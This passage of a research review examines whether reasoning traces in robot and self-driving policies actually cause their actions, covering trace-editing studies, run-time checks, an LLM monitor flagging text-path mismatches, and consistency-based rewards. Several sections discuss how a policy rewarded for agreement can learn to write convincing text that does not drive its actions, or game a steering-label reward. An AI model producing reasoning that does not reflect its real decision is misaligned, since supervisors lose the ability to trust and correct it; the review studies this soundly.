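The exception is Karnik and colleagues' edit to object identity. It should also have caused a conflict, but the success rate was 87%, compared with 86% for the original text. If their 100 episodes were spread evenly over the four suites, Trinh and colleagues' figures would predict a loss of about 8 percentage points. The interval around Karnik and colleagues' result runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7.

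The edits differed in strength. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name they found in every trace. Karnik and colleagues changed only claims about identity and left a trace alone if it had none, so a correct name could have survived elsewhere in the text. That can't fully explain why their edits did no harm, because gibberish contains no correct names and did no harm in their study either. But when Trinh and colleagues replaced whole traces with random tokens, success fell by 5.3 points on average and by 16.5 on the Goal suite. In Yin and colleagues' test with random text, the average loss was 11.7 points.

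A difference between checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) could explain part of this. Yin and colleagues tested random text on a version saved before reinforcement learning, while Karnik and colleagues used one saved after it. Trinh and colleagues describe theirs only as the released checkpoint, but an earlier version of their paper states that it had gone through reinforcement learning, so the two 2026 studies probably used much the same policy. The mix of tasks is a more likely cause. If few of Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes came from the Goal suite, wrong names and gibberish would have had little chance to hurt performance. Running Trinh and colleagues' swaps on those same episodes and reporting each suite separately would settle the question.

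Redundancy can't explain the difference between the arm and the car either, because Alpamayo 1.5 also has cameras that show it the road. Training probably can explain it, since NVIDIA rewarded agreement between the text and the path, while DeepThinkVLA's reward depended only on success and format.

These results suggest that editing the trace is of limited use to someone supervising DeepThinkVLA. When the robot has the wrong goal, correcting the instruction restores success to about 97%, while correcting only the trace raises it to 59%. Editing the trace would be more valuable for corrections that don't belong in an instruction, such as telling the robot that its gripper is empty, but TRUST made thousands of such corrections and the robot succeeded no more often.

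## Checking or training a policy so that it does what its text says

TRUST made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate, but the robot arm's success rate didn't change. Two other methods are meant to make a policy's actions match its text. One checks candidate actions against the text before the robot moves, and the other rewards agreement between text and action during training.

### Choosing the action that fits the plan

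*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run-time check called SEAL. The researchers fine-tuned π0 to generate a plan, a list of finished steps, and the next step, such as picking up the soup. On tasks from its smallest training set, the policy's plans were always correct. Most failures came from the movement, such as when the arm grasped the cream cheese instead of the soup.

SEAL leaves the plan and the policy's parameters unchanged and works in three stages:

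1. The policy samples ten candidate action sequences for the current step. Each one runs until the policy would next generate text.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play out the candidates and supply the images the policy needs along the way.
3. GPT-4o receives the text of the step, an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted result. It judges whether the result fulfils the step, and the robot executes the first candidate that passes.

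All tests used simulated LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task. V-GPS, one of the comparison methods, also samples ten candidates from a policy without text, but picks short action chunks using a learned score. The table averages the per-task results for policies trained on the largest dataset.

| Test | No text | No text, V-GPS | Text, no check | Text and SEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
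| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 46% |
| New combinations of known skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

(For familiar tasks without the check, the paper's own summary gives 89%, which makes SEAL's gain look slightly larger.)

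SEAL helped most where the policy often failed but sometimes produced a good attempt. It can't help when all ten candidates fail. On two of the 13 new combinations, success reached only 4%. With the smallest training set, success on new combinations was 18% without the check and 16% with it.

These results depend on nearly perfect predictions, because the simulator that predicts the outcomes also runs the test. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and Wu and colleagues tested neither. The comparison with V-GPS doesn't show how much the written plan contributes, because V-GPS had no simulator to predict outcomes. Giving GPT-4o the user's instruction instead of the plan, with the same simulator and ten candidates, would have shown that.

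Average computing time per action step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. Some waits are much longer than the average, since each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds in the background. The breakdown lists the time for sampling and checking but not for simulation. Unlike a simulated robot, which can wait for an answer, a real one might have to stop in the middle of a task.

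### Why the filter makes text a better forecast

The toy robot from the first section shows how this filter affects the text. The robot still writes "left" or "right" and reaches for the cup. Each is correct 95% of the time, with no connection between them. With the filter, the robot samples ten independent reaches, and a perfect checker picks one that matches the text. If none matches, the robot executes one of the ten anyway.

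Agreement between text and action rises from 90.5% to 97%, so the text is a better forecast of the action. But the text still affects only which of the ten reaches the robot executes, not how they are generated. This gives an operator some control, limited to the reaches the policy happens to sample. If the cup is on the right and someone changes the text to "left", at least one of the ten reaches goes left in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of cases, compared with 5% for a single reach.

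Selection alone could produce much of SEAL's improvement. The policy receives the plan as input, so its candidates may well depend on it, but the study includes no test that changes the plan and looks at the unfiltered candidates.

The filter also makes the robot follow wrong plans. When the toy robot's text is wrong, its arm reaches the cup 95% of the time without the filter but only 60% with it. Overall success still rises from 95% to 98%, because the text is usually right. If the text were right less than about 88% of the time, the robot would do better without the filter.

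SEAL has the same weakness, because GPT-4o receives the current step but not the user's instruction. If the plan named the cream cheese when the user had asked for soup, the check would reject every candidate that picked up the soup. Wu and colleagues didn't test this case. Comparing the plan with the instruction first would catch some of these errors.

### Raising an alarm instead

A less demanding check only raises an alarm when text and action disagree, and doesn't choose an action. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on 150 outputs of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators first judged the texts without seeing the paths and found a third of them unreliable, mostly because they made claims about the scene that the camera images didn't support. Texts that called for a lane change were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. The team chose scenes for variety,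 so the rate in ordinary driving may be different.

Of the 100 outputs with reliable text, 26 had paths that didn't match it. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, though only nine paths were unsafe in total.

The best monitor was Claude Opus 5.5 given the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. In one case, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, although the text called for a nudge to the left. The lane curved right, and the car did move left within it. Manalu and colleagues' left-right test, described in the driving section, would have counted that path as a mismatch.

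When used as a safety alarm, the same monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect check of whether path and text agree would have passed them. Yu and colleagues also tested the monitor only after people had removed the third of the texts they judged unreliable, which nobody would do in a moving car.

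### When the driving improves and the text doesn't

Run-time checks don't change the policy, but training could in principle make it follow its text without a filter. Foutter and colleagues first examined how reward training had affected the text of an Alpamayo model. They compared the model before and after this training on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the team compared the errors in the two paths.

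Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the new text was better than the old, but the path also often improved where the text had stayed the same or become worse. The team calls the link between reasoning quality and driving "inconclusive", which is fair, since the results come from one annotator and 200 samples split into several groups.

Unchanged text also doesn't prove that the text and the path are disconnected. "Slow down for the car ahead" describes both a smooth stop and a late, hard one, so a model can learn to brake better without changing its text.

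### A causal definition and five checks

Foutter and colleagues' own planner generates a scene description z₁, a reason for the manoeuvre z₂ and a decision z₃, such as yielding while staying in lane. It then generates the path a. The chain in their definition of a faithful trace, outlined in the first section, is then:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The causal condition describes what must happen when someone overwrites part k with a new text z′ₖ:

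p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier parts) = E[p(a | z₃)]

Here "do" means that the new text comes from outside the model. E is an average over the later parts that the model would generate from the new text. If k is 3, there are no later parts, and z₃ is the new text itself. The image o and the earlier parts appear only on the left, so they can't affect the path by any other route.

No practical planner could reach this ideal or the strict bottleneck described in the first section. Staying in lane requires a different path on a bend than on a straight road, and the team's own planner receives the image when it generates the path.

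Testing the condition would require text edits, which the team considers impractical to use directly as a training goal. It uses five consistency checks instead:

1. Does the scene description match the image?
2. Does the reason follow from the scene description?
3. Does the decision follow from the reason?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path do what the reason implies?

The fifth check is meant to catch a path that fits a broad decision such as "yield" but not the reason given for it. Under the labelling instructions, the second check compares the reason with the image, so the labels don't test whether the reason matches the scene description.

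Given a perfect judge, a policy that met the causal condition would pass all five checks, so failing one is evidence against a trace. But passing all five doesn't show that the trace caused the action, because a policy can compute its path straight from the image and still generate text that fits, as the toy robot usually does.

### Pinocchio: turning the checks into a reward

To apply the checks to many thousands of outputs, the team trained Pinocchio, a critic (a network that scores another network's output). Its 40,000 training examples came in equal parts from annotated human driving, the planner's own outputs, traces with one part swapped in from another example, and traces into which a language model had inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled them all. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on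 the check. Pinocchio's average accuracy on held-out examples was 87%, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

The planner's reward has three parts with equal weight:

reward = −(path error in metres) + Σ log P(consistent) + format reward

The sum adds the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, so one clear contradiction can outweigh four good checks. A check with a 90% chance of being consistent lowers the sum by 0.1 points, while one with a 1% chance lowers it by 4.6 points, as much as an extra 4.6 metres of average path error.

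The team trained several versions of the planner from the same starting point and tested them on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. All the training data came from the United States.

| Reward used in training | Path error | Passed all five checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reward training) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to a reference trace and path | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
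| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Path less probable after text for another manoeuvre | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Path accuracy, Pinocchio and format | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's main faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are in percentage points, over the reference-trace reward and the path-accuracy reward respectively. On American scenes, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. They came with a path error 3.7% higher than under the path-accuracy reward, slightly less than the roughly 5% the paper states.

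Rewarding only path accuracy, with no reward for consistent text, raised the pass rate by almost 16 points. Better driving brings the path closer to what a sensible text would recommend, so part of any rise in agreement between text and path may not come from the text influencing the path.

The fifth reward in the table comes closest to the causal definition. The planner received text for a different manoeuvre and earned the reward if its original path then became less probable. The pass rate was almost the same as with the path-accuracy reward, but that can't show whether the method worked, because consistency checks don't measure whether the text influences the path. Editing the text in the finished planners would have shown this, but the team didn't run that test.

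### Sixty-six altered scenes

The team used Gemini to add a hazard to the image of each of 66 scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist, and to judge whether the planner's text and path changed in response. The 1.6-fold improvement in the paper's abstract refers to cases where both changed and agreed with each other. This happened in 7.6% of scenes for Pinocchio's planner and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, or about five scenes against three, which is too small a difference to show that either planner is better.

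The separate scores are more informative. Pinocchio's planner changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard and called for a reaction in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the planner reacted to a hazard that its text omitted or described only vaguely. Those reactions may have been good driving, but they don't meet the causal definition because they didn't come from the text.

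### What a reward for agreement can teach

A policy rewarded for agreement between its text and its action can earn the reward by changing the action to fit the text, or by changing the text to fit an action it would have taken anyway. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists "reward-driven decoupling" among the failure patterns of driving models.

Pinocchio's reward leaves both routes open, because training adjusts the text as well as the path. Under the labelling instructions, Gemini should count a reason as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about the car's movement, so a planner could also score better on that check by giving vaguer reasons. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the finished planners, so training may have taught the planner what Gemini accepts. The reported scores would look much the same if the planner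 had learned to write more convincing text without following it, though none of this shows that it did.

*Alpamayo-R1*, by contrast, describes a fixed training rule that gives a point if the manoeuvre in the text matches the path in both speed and direction, and no point if the rule can't identify a manoeuvre in the text. This discourages vague wording, but the model can still earn the point by changing its text to suit its path. Alpamayo 1.5's response to edited sentences suggests that this kind of training can make the text influence the path, but that version also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

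*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that drives through roadworks. The model generates reasoning, one of five steering labels (such as "steer left") and a path. The team rewarded it only for correct formatting and for choosing a label that matched the curve of the path. Agreement between label and path rose from 80.2% to 100%, but the team measured it with the same rule it had used for the reward.

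This rule doesn't check whether the steering is right, so a model that always wrote "go straight" and drove straight would get the full reward. WorkDrive's model didn't rely entirely on that shortcut, since its collision rate fell from 11.5% to 7.0% and its average path error fell by 3%. But most of its earlier mismatches were straight paths labeled as steering left or right, and changing only the labels would have fixed those. The reward also ignores the reasoning paragraph, so perfect agreement between label and path doesn't show whether the stated reasons affect the driving.

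Another option is to improve the text that the model learns from. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a rule-based planner to produce training paths and converts the planner's record of constraints, safety checks and scores into reasoning text. This text gives the real reasons for each path, whereas ECoT's training text gave reasons that Gemini had made up afterwards. But a network trained to reproduce both could still compute the path without using the text.

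### Rewarding only the action

Training can't teach a policy to write more convincing text if it can't change the text. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for robot arms with a method called CoRAct. One part of the policy generates a short description of the next movement and the point in the camera image where the gripper should end up. Another part turns random noise into an action chunk. CoRAct freezes both parts and trains only a small network that chooses the starting noise.

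For each training example, this network tries eight starting points. The reward is higher if the resulting action matches the described movement and if a predicted future image shows the gripper at the stated point. After training, the robot needs only one sample per action, so it avoids SEAL's waiting time.

The average distance between the described and generated movements fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres, and agreement on opening or closing the gripper rose from 70% to 92%. Task success rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another.

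These gains don't show that the policy follows its text more closely. During training, the descriptions came from the demonstrated movements, so an action that matched the text also matched the demonstration. The small network may have learned to imitate people better, which would also raise agreement with the text.

A further test separates the two explanations better. When the policy got stuck on two difficult tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected its movement description.

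| Policy | Inserting a flower | Handling a chemistry tube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24% | 22% |
| Trained with CoRAct | 26% | 30% |
| Original, with corrected text | 52% | 40% |
| Trained with CoRAct, with corrected text | 66% | 52% |

Corrections helped even without the extra training, so the text already influenced the arm. They helped more after the training, adding 40 points instead of 28 on the flower task and 22 instead of 18 on the tube task. Both differences favor the training, but if each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the main tests, either could be due to chance. Testing contrary and meaningless edits as well would have given stronger evidence that the arm follows what the text means.

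The drawback is that a supervisor learns very little from the text. In simulation, it consists mostly of numbers for distance, rotation, gripper state and image position, because those are easy to compare with an action. People would find subgoals and longer plans more useful to read and correct, but Zhang and colleagues leave those to future work.

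## Explanations written after the fact, and what people gain from them

An explanation can be useful even if it never influenced the robot. If a robot drops a pot of water on its way to the stove, a separate program can go through the recordings and write an account to help people work out what went wrong. Anyone with the recording can check a claim like "the robot dropped the pot at 00:36", even though the account may not reliably explain how a neural network chose the movement.

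### Tying an explanation to what the network looks at

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to make explanations reflect more closely what caused a driving network's behaviour. They distinguish "introspective" explanations, which draw on the network's internal state, from rationalisations, which only justify its behaviour afterwards.

Their driving network computes acceleration and changes of course from dashcam images, and maps how much attention it gives each part of the image. A second network takes the acceleration and change of course and generates a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". The team trained the driving network first and then froze it, so the sentence can't affect the driving.

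The team built three versions of the second network. Two are introspective: one uses the driving network's attention map directly, and the other produces its own map but is penalised in training for differing from the driving network's. The third, the rationalising version, produces its own map without this penalty. In one example, the driving network attended to the car in front. Both introspective versions gave that car's slow speed as the reason, while the rationalising version stated that the car was turning right.

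Sharing an attention map links an explanation only weakly to the driving, because the same part of an image can contain both a traffic light and a car, and attending to it doesn't prove that it affected the driving. Kim and colleagues leave the task of filtering out regions that had no effect to later work. The wording also came from online workers, who watched 77 hours of human driving and explained it as if they were driving instructors, without input from the drivers.

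Judges then rated explanations for 250 video clips. At least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the version with the penalty, 62.4% of those from the version with the shared map, and 64.0% of the rationalisations. The best and worst versions differed by only nine clips, which could easily be chance. The ratings also measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are.

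Kim and colleagues suggest that the shared map may have done worst because the driving network also looks at places where, for instance, a stop sign could have been. Checking an empty street corner may be part of the driving decision, but it is hard to explain convincingly.

### REFLECT: from recordings to a diagnosis

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built a system that explains what happened without trying to explain a network's decisions. It works in three stages:

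1. Software converts the recordings into text. It lists the objects, their states and their positions relative to each other, and labels sounds such as running water.
2. It keeps the moments when something changed, a sound started or stopped, or a step of the plan ended.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each step achieved its goal. If one didn't, GPT-4 receives the earlier events and looks for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

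In the pot example, the robot failed to put the pot on the burner at 00:44 because its gripper was empty. The log included the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so GPT-4 traced the failure back to that moment.

The team tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures, where it had perfect information about the objects. People compared its explanations with the known causes and accepted 88.4% of those for failed movements and 84.2% of those for faulty plans. On 30 real recordings, where the software had to recognise the objects itself, they accepted 68.8% and 78.6%, or 22 explanations in total. Without sound, REFLECT correctly explained 8 of the 16 real movement failures, down from 11.

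The team also tested whether the explanations helped a robot recover. A language model wrote a new plan after each simulated failure. After failed movements, the new plan worked in 79.1% of cases with REFLECT's explanation and 41.9% without it. In one case, a mug wouldn't fit into a coffee machine because a cup was already inside. The model had the robot remove the cup first when it was given the explanation, but repeated the original plan when it wasn't.

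These results don't show that REFLECT can explain a learned policy, because in the real recordings a person moved the arm by remote control to imitate a failing robot, and the simulated robot used ready-made commands such as "pick up". "The robot dropped the pot" may be enough explanation for someone who wants to finish the task. An engineer would also want to know why the grip failed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT is less effective for failures of low-level control.

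### RONAR: helping people find the fault

In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an account helps people. Their system, RONAR, narrates the behaviour of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. A language model separately summarises the camera images, joint readings and state of the plan, then combines the summaries into a narration. Users can choose brief alerts, a general account or a detailed version for debugging.

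Stretch followed a programmed sequence of steps, such as driving to the table and looking for the cup, and RONAR received the current step directly. A narrator for a VLA that produces no subtask would instead have to infer the robot's goal from its movements.

The study had 24 participants, mostly young and highly educated. Their experience with robots varied, but few knew Stretch. They diagnosed four recorded failures from the task of putting a dirty cup in the sink: two in navigation, one in handling an object and one in detecting an object. Each participant used a different interface for each failure:

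- the robot's video
- the video with plots of all the sensor readings
- the video with selected frames and the robot's current step
- the third interface with RONAR's narration added

Four failures can be paired with four interfaces in 24 ways, and each participant got a different pairing. Participants first typed the time of the failure. They then received the correct time and wrote one or two sentences about the cause. Three robotics experts marked these answers. A supervisor timed both tasks with a stopwatch.

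Wang and colleagues report that participants were fastest and most accurate with the narration, but describe its accuracy as similar to that of plain video, so the clearer benefit was speed. Adding sensor plots to the video didn't make people more accurate. The paper plots accuracy and time, but its text gives only the direction of the differences. With 24 answers per interface, even a gap of about 25 percentage points in accuracy could be due to chance.

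The third and fourth interfaces differed only in the narration, so comparing them is a good test of whether the narration helped. It is less clear how it helped, because participants may simply have copied a statement in the narration that something went wrong. Copying saves time when the narration is right but could mislead people when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues don't separate correct narrations from incorrect ones, so we can't tell whether participants would have caught a mistake.

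### What a helper needs to know

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which information helps people without robotics training assist a robot that has stopped. In a simulated kitchen, a robot tried to move an object from a table to a counter and failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away. Seventy people recruited online first diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more either without help or with one of four types of explanation.

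The simplest explanations gave only the failed action, for example that the robot couldn't find the object. The others added the reason (the object was hidden), the last action the robot had completed, or both. People's diagnoses improved more with the reason than with the failed action alone. Compared with no explanation, the reason also helped them choose the right fix. The fullest explanations helped even with internal faults that weren't visible in the scene.

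Some of the improvement in diagnosis comes from the experiment's design, because an explanation that includes the reason already contains the answer. The improvement in choosing a fix is better evidence that explanations help, since participants still had to work out what to do about a hidden object.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations from data about the robot and its surroundings. The network was trained on failures in the kitchen and tested on failures in an office. Its explanations clearly helped people identify causes, but the improvement in choosing fixes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that these explanations worked as well as hand-written ones, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that.

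The robot in these experiments had separate functions for finding, grasping and lifting objects, and its software recorded which one had failed. A VLA that turns images directly into movements provides no such record, so explaining its failures would require more inference.

### Guardian: a detector that explains its own verdict

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to detect robot failures by comparing images from before and after each step with a description of what the robot was supposed to do. The model describes and analyses the images, then classifies the step as a success or failure. It can also check a plan before the robot starts. A larger model wrote the training traces after receiving the reason for each failure.

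An annotator checked 300 of Guardian's traces, 100 from each of three real-world test sets. The verdict matched the trace's analysis every time. When a verdict was wrong, the annotator looked for the first mistake in the trace. In 75%, 68% and 93% of the errors on the three sets, that mistake was a wrong description of the images. In the rest, the description was correct but the conclusion was wrong. Given Guardian's accuracy, each sample of 100 probably contained only 15 to 20 errors, so these percentages are rough. They still suggest that a supervisor should check the description first. In one example, Guardian labeled a grasp successful although the robot had failed to pick up the plate.

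Pacaud and colleagues call the match between analysis and verdict "faithfulness", and conclude that the trace shows how Guardian reached its decision. But the match is a form of text-action agreement, with a verdict in place of an action. To test whether the description affects the verdict, they would have to edit the description. A version of Guardian that learned to write traces but gave its verdicts without them was right 81% of the time on movements and 83% on plans, compared with 83% and 84% for the version that wrote them out. Guardian therefore keeps most of its accuracy when it writes nothing at test time, as several robot policies do.

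Even a faithful trace would explain only Guardian's verdict. If Guardian reports that the robot picked up the wrong block, that report is based on the result, and Guardian has no access to the policy that chose the block.

Detecting a failure can be useful even without a written explanation. The team connected Guardian to a robot that could retry a failed step up to three times, using Guardian's written reasoning as a hint. Over 120 attempts on three real tasks, the robot succeeded 43 times without a detector and 82 times with Guardian. It succeeded 74 times with a detector trained on the same failures but without written reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from detecting failures and retrying, and Guardian's eight additional successes over the other detector could be due to chance.

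### Causes that images don't show

Guardian misread images, but sometimes the cause of a failure isn't visible in the images. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery, and trained classifiers to identify the cause. A classifier using data from the robot's force and gripper sensors was right 98.6% of the time. The best image classifier reached 54.5%, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common cause. But when the robot couldn't find an object, a classifier using only images identified the cause with 91.0% accuracy.

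This contrast is partly due to the simulator, which doesn't show weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. But the experiment shows that a narrator can see a failure clearly and still lack the information to explain it.

Pathak and Krishna then tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each received eight images and a list of possible causes, including the option "cannot be determined". A good diagnostician would often choose that option for dropped objects and rarely for missing ones. But the order of the options had a large effect on the models' choices. Qwen2.5-VL chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when that option was listed last, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was listed first.

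Cosmos-Reason2 came closest to the right pattern. It almost always answered "cannot be determined" for dropped objects, and when that option was listed first, it nearly always gave a cause for missing ones. But when the option was listed last, it declined to diagnose in both cases, and its diagnoses were little better than guessing. Its stated confidence for dropped objects was always 100, even when it answered "cannot be determined".

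Given only images, none of the six models identified why objects were dropped more accurately than always guessing the most common cause, which was right 40% of the time. Given a ten-line summary of the force data instead, four of them did, with accuracies of 46% to 54%, though these gains are uncertain because the test had only 35 dropped objects. Similarly, RONAR was 50% better at locating failures and 19% better at explaining them with data from the robot's joints and plan than with vision alone.

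Another option is to ask a person. Pathak and Krishna calculate when this is worthwhile, using a correct repair as the unit of cost. A wrong repair adds 10 and a question costs 3. The answer is correct 80% of the time, vague 15% and wrong 5%. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so a robot that is right less often than that should ask. When they had to give a cause for a dropped object, most of the models were right about 31% of the time, so they should have asked at this penalty for asking but not at much higher ones. None adjusted properly to the penalty, and three asked almost every time, however large it was.

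Asking helped four models a great deal, bringing their accuracy to between 70% and 81%, close to the reliability of the answers. But the "person" they asked was a script that used the same words as the list of causes. When the script gave the same information in more natural language, such as saying that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8%. Pathak and Krishna didn't test human speakers, or whether people could diagnose the failures from the images.

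### Trust without a diagnosis

An explanation can also affect how much people trust a robot. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people without robotics experience solve six tangram puzzles with a robot. In three of the puzzles, the robot deliberately failed by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one.

The robot reacted in one of three scripted ways. It carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and apologised. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also fixed the problem itself.

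After these two kinds of failure, participants trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the problem in either way than if it carried on silently. Naming and fixing the mistake didn't earn significantly more trust than the vague apology. When the robot froze, its reaction made no reliable difference to trust. Silence left some participants unsure what to do, and one wrote of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

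The vague apology contained no diagnosis, so higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate or useful. A false explanation might have earned the robot just as much trust, but Tabatabaei and colleagues didn't test this, because the scripted explanations always described the real failure. They also measured trust with ratings rather than by how well people caught or corrected the robot's mistakes.

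### Do people benefit from a policy's own reasoning?

None of the user studies above gave participants text that a learned policy had generated before acting. A brief search found no controlled studies in which people outside the research team used such text to predict, stop or correct a robot's actions.

The claim that people can use the reasoning trace is nevertheless common. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes ECoT's output as rationales that "users can correct via language". Trinh and colleagues note that the papers that introduced reasoning policies present the trace as something a person can read and edit to correct the robot. A person did supply the corrections in the ECoT experiments, but the experiments did not compare operators who could read the trace with operators who could only watch the robot.

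That comparison matters because the benefit of the text isn't obvious. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA generated a trace that described a drawer as still closed and included an instruction to open it, although the drawer was already open. A supervisor who noticed the error could stop the robot before it wasted a movement. But someone who could see the drawer might react just as quickly without the text.

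RONAR's study design could be adapted to test this. Participants would watch the first part of a recording of a robot, then predict its next movement and decide whether to stop it. Some would see only the video, while others would also get the policy's own trace, a trace from another attempt at the same task, or a description written by a separate model from the same video. The recordings would need to include successful attempts with false traces, so that text that prompted unnecessary stops would score worse. If the policy's own trace helped no more than the separate model's description, observers would gain nothing from the text having come from the policy.
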